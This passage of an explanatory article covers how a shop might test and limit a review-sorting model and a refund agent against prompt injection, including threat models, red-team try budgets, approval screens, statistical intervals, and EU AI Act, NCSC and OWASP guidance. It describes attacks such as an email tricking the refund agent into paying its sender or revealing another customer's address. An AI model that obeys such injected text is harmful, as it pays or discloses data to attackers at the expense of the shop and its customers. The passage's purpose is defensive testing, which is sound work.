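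Prudentia can also prompt a person to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This saves time, but the person must notice anything wrong with the email when endorsing it, because there may be no later check.

Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve the necessary actions and stop the malicious ones, so the experiment didn't test whether people make good decisions. They also counted approvals only for tasks that the agent completed, which leaves out the time people would spend on failed tasks. They leave the design of the approval screen to future work and warn that an attacker might manipulate what it shows.

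For the refund agent, the screen should therefore show the order record and the customer's original email, not only the agent's summary of them. If the shop pays 200 refunds a day and 20 of them exceed €50, an employee could probably check those 20 properly. The €500 daily cap would limit the loss from the rest.

### A testing procedure

The shop still needs to know how often the sorter and the agent fail within these limits. The tests should cover the whole system, including the code around the model. Evtimov and colleagues found that weaknesses often came from how ordinary code combined the outputs of several models.

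**A deployer should write down the threat model.** For the sorter, the attacker could be the rival seller, with five accounts. For the refund agent, it could be a customer with a genuine order who knows which model the shop uses and can send 100 emails. The shop should also compare what an attacker could gain with what an attack costs. Since refunds can't exceed the price paid, an attacker with one order can at best get the goods for free.

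The employee reads only the reviews that the sorter labelled negative, so they can notice harmless reviews held back by mistake but not complaints that the sorter published. To find those, someone has to check a random sample of published reviews. The sample should include enough text in each language the shop's customers use, since typing errors can reduce the sorter's accuracy much more in some languages than in others.

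Failure rates for natural variation and for attacks are more informative when reported separately. Suppose a test contains 900 ordinary emails, of which the agent mishandles 1%, and 100 attacks, of which 30% succeed. The combined failure rate is 3.9%, which is neither the failure rate on ordinary emails nor the success rate of attacks, and it would change if the tester added more attacks.

The testers who attack the system should have its prompt, the rules for refunds and a description of its defences. They could get 500 tries at each of several goals, such as obtaining another customer's address, in a copy of the system that can't pay out real money. The shop should report how many goals they reached after 1, 10, 100 and 500 tries at each, since repeated tries can succeed where one fails.

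Payment records show whether a refund went out, so only the replies need a judge. To check the judge's accuracy, people should label samples of both ordinary replies and replies to attacks, because its error rates may differ between them.

**Report intervals.** If people check 1,000 complaints and find that the sorter labelled 30 of them positive, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 2.1% to 4.3%. For attacks, repeated runs of the same attack shouldn't count as separate evidence. Randori's perfect score with MiMo-v2.5 came from 141 runs of only 47 combinations of task and attack. When all n trials succeed, the lower end of the interval that Garby and colleagues use is

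$$\frac{n}{n + 1.96^2}.$$

With n = 47 this gives 92.4%, but with n = 141 it would have given a misleadingly precise 97.3%.

The shop should repeat the test after every change, because a new model, a reworded prompt or an extra tool can alter the results. A small sample may not reveal the difference. In 300 emails, the shop would expect three failures at a 1% failure rate and six at 2%, a gap that could easily be chance. Running the same emails before and after the change helps, because people can then read every case where the agent's decision changed. The shop should also repeat the test on a schedule, in case the supplier updates the model without notice.

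### What the law and official guidance ask for

The EU's AI Act has the most direct legal requirement. Article 15, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It treats errors and inconsistencies separately from attacks by outsiders, and it names adversarial examples. But it sets no minimum score, and although providers must declare their system's accuracy in its instructions, the article doesn't require them to declare a robustness score. It leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods whose development the Commission is supposed to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) is a legal analysis meant to help with that work.

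As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards, among other reasons. They are now due to apply to most stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI covered by existing product safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028.

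High-risk systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The clause doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying language model is a significant change, even though it could invalidate every earlier test.

Article 15 would probably not apply to the shop. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses, and sorting reviews or paying refunds doesn't resemble any of them. Article 15 could apply to a company that used a similar classifier to sort job applications.

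In the NCSC post, which is advice and not law, David C explains that language models don't enforce any boundary between instructions and data, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He recommends limits that don't depend on the model, along with logs that could reveal an attacker's failed attempts. He also warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a phrase in endless ways, and against products that claim to stop prompt injection.

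In August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published its latest list of the ten main risks for language model applications. Prompt injection is again first. Excessive agency, which includes giving a model more tools or permissions than it needs, rose from sixth to third. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP advises developers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's defences, and to restrict what the model can do.

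Neither the NCSC post nor the OWASP advice that Coker describes sets a measurable threshold. A useful threshold would have to come with a threat model that specifies the attack and its budget. If a law required 80% accuracy under TextFooler but set no query budget, a company could pass by allowing the attack very few queries. Both the threat model and the required score would need updating as attacks improve.

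### Few recorded incidents

Prompt injection's first place in OWASP's ranking of risks mostly reflects expert opinion. A vote among practitioners counted for about 75% of the ranking, and recorded incidents for only about 25%. OWASP used 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to Cyber Security News. If it had ranked risks by incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten.

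These numbers give some support to the view that ordinary controls are enough. If prompt injection were easy to exploit for profit, more cases should have become public by now. Evtimov and colleagues also found that simple attacks were more likely in practice than sophisticated adversarial examples, but considered the simple attacks just as hard to defend against.

OWASP attributes the low number of successful prompt injection attacks in public databases to companies' hard work to stop them. That may be true, but the low count could also mean that few people have tried, or that victims didn't notice or kept quiet. The shop also can't turn the count into a failure rate, because it doesn't show how many agents were exposed or what they were allowed to do.

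A low count of prompt injection attacks today is also weak evidence about what will happen once agents that can spend money or send data, which are still fairly new, become common. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker can take control of a website's database by typing text into the site. Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites.

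Fogel, who works for a security company, calls prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem. Fogel's talk covered the popular rule of thumb that an agent should not combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the ability to communicate with outsiders unless a person approves its actions. The refund agent has all three. Fogel cautioned that attacks can work with only two. An email could trick the refund agent into paying the sender even if the agent had no access to private data.

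David C concludes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. This seems right, and it doesn't rule out every agent. The shop can accept a refund agent that loses at most €500 a day, because it can afford that loss. It should not accept an agent that can read every customer's records and email them to any address. A spending cap wouldn't limit the damage, and the shop couldn't undo the disclosure.
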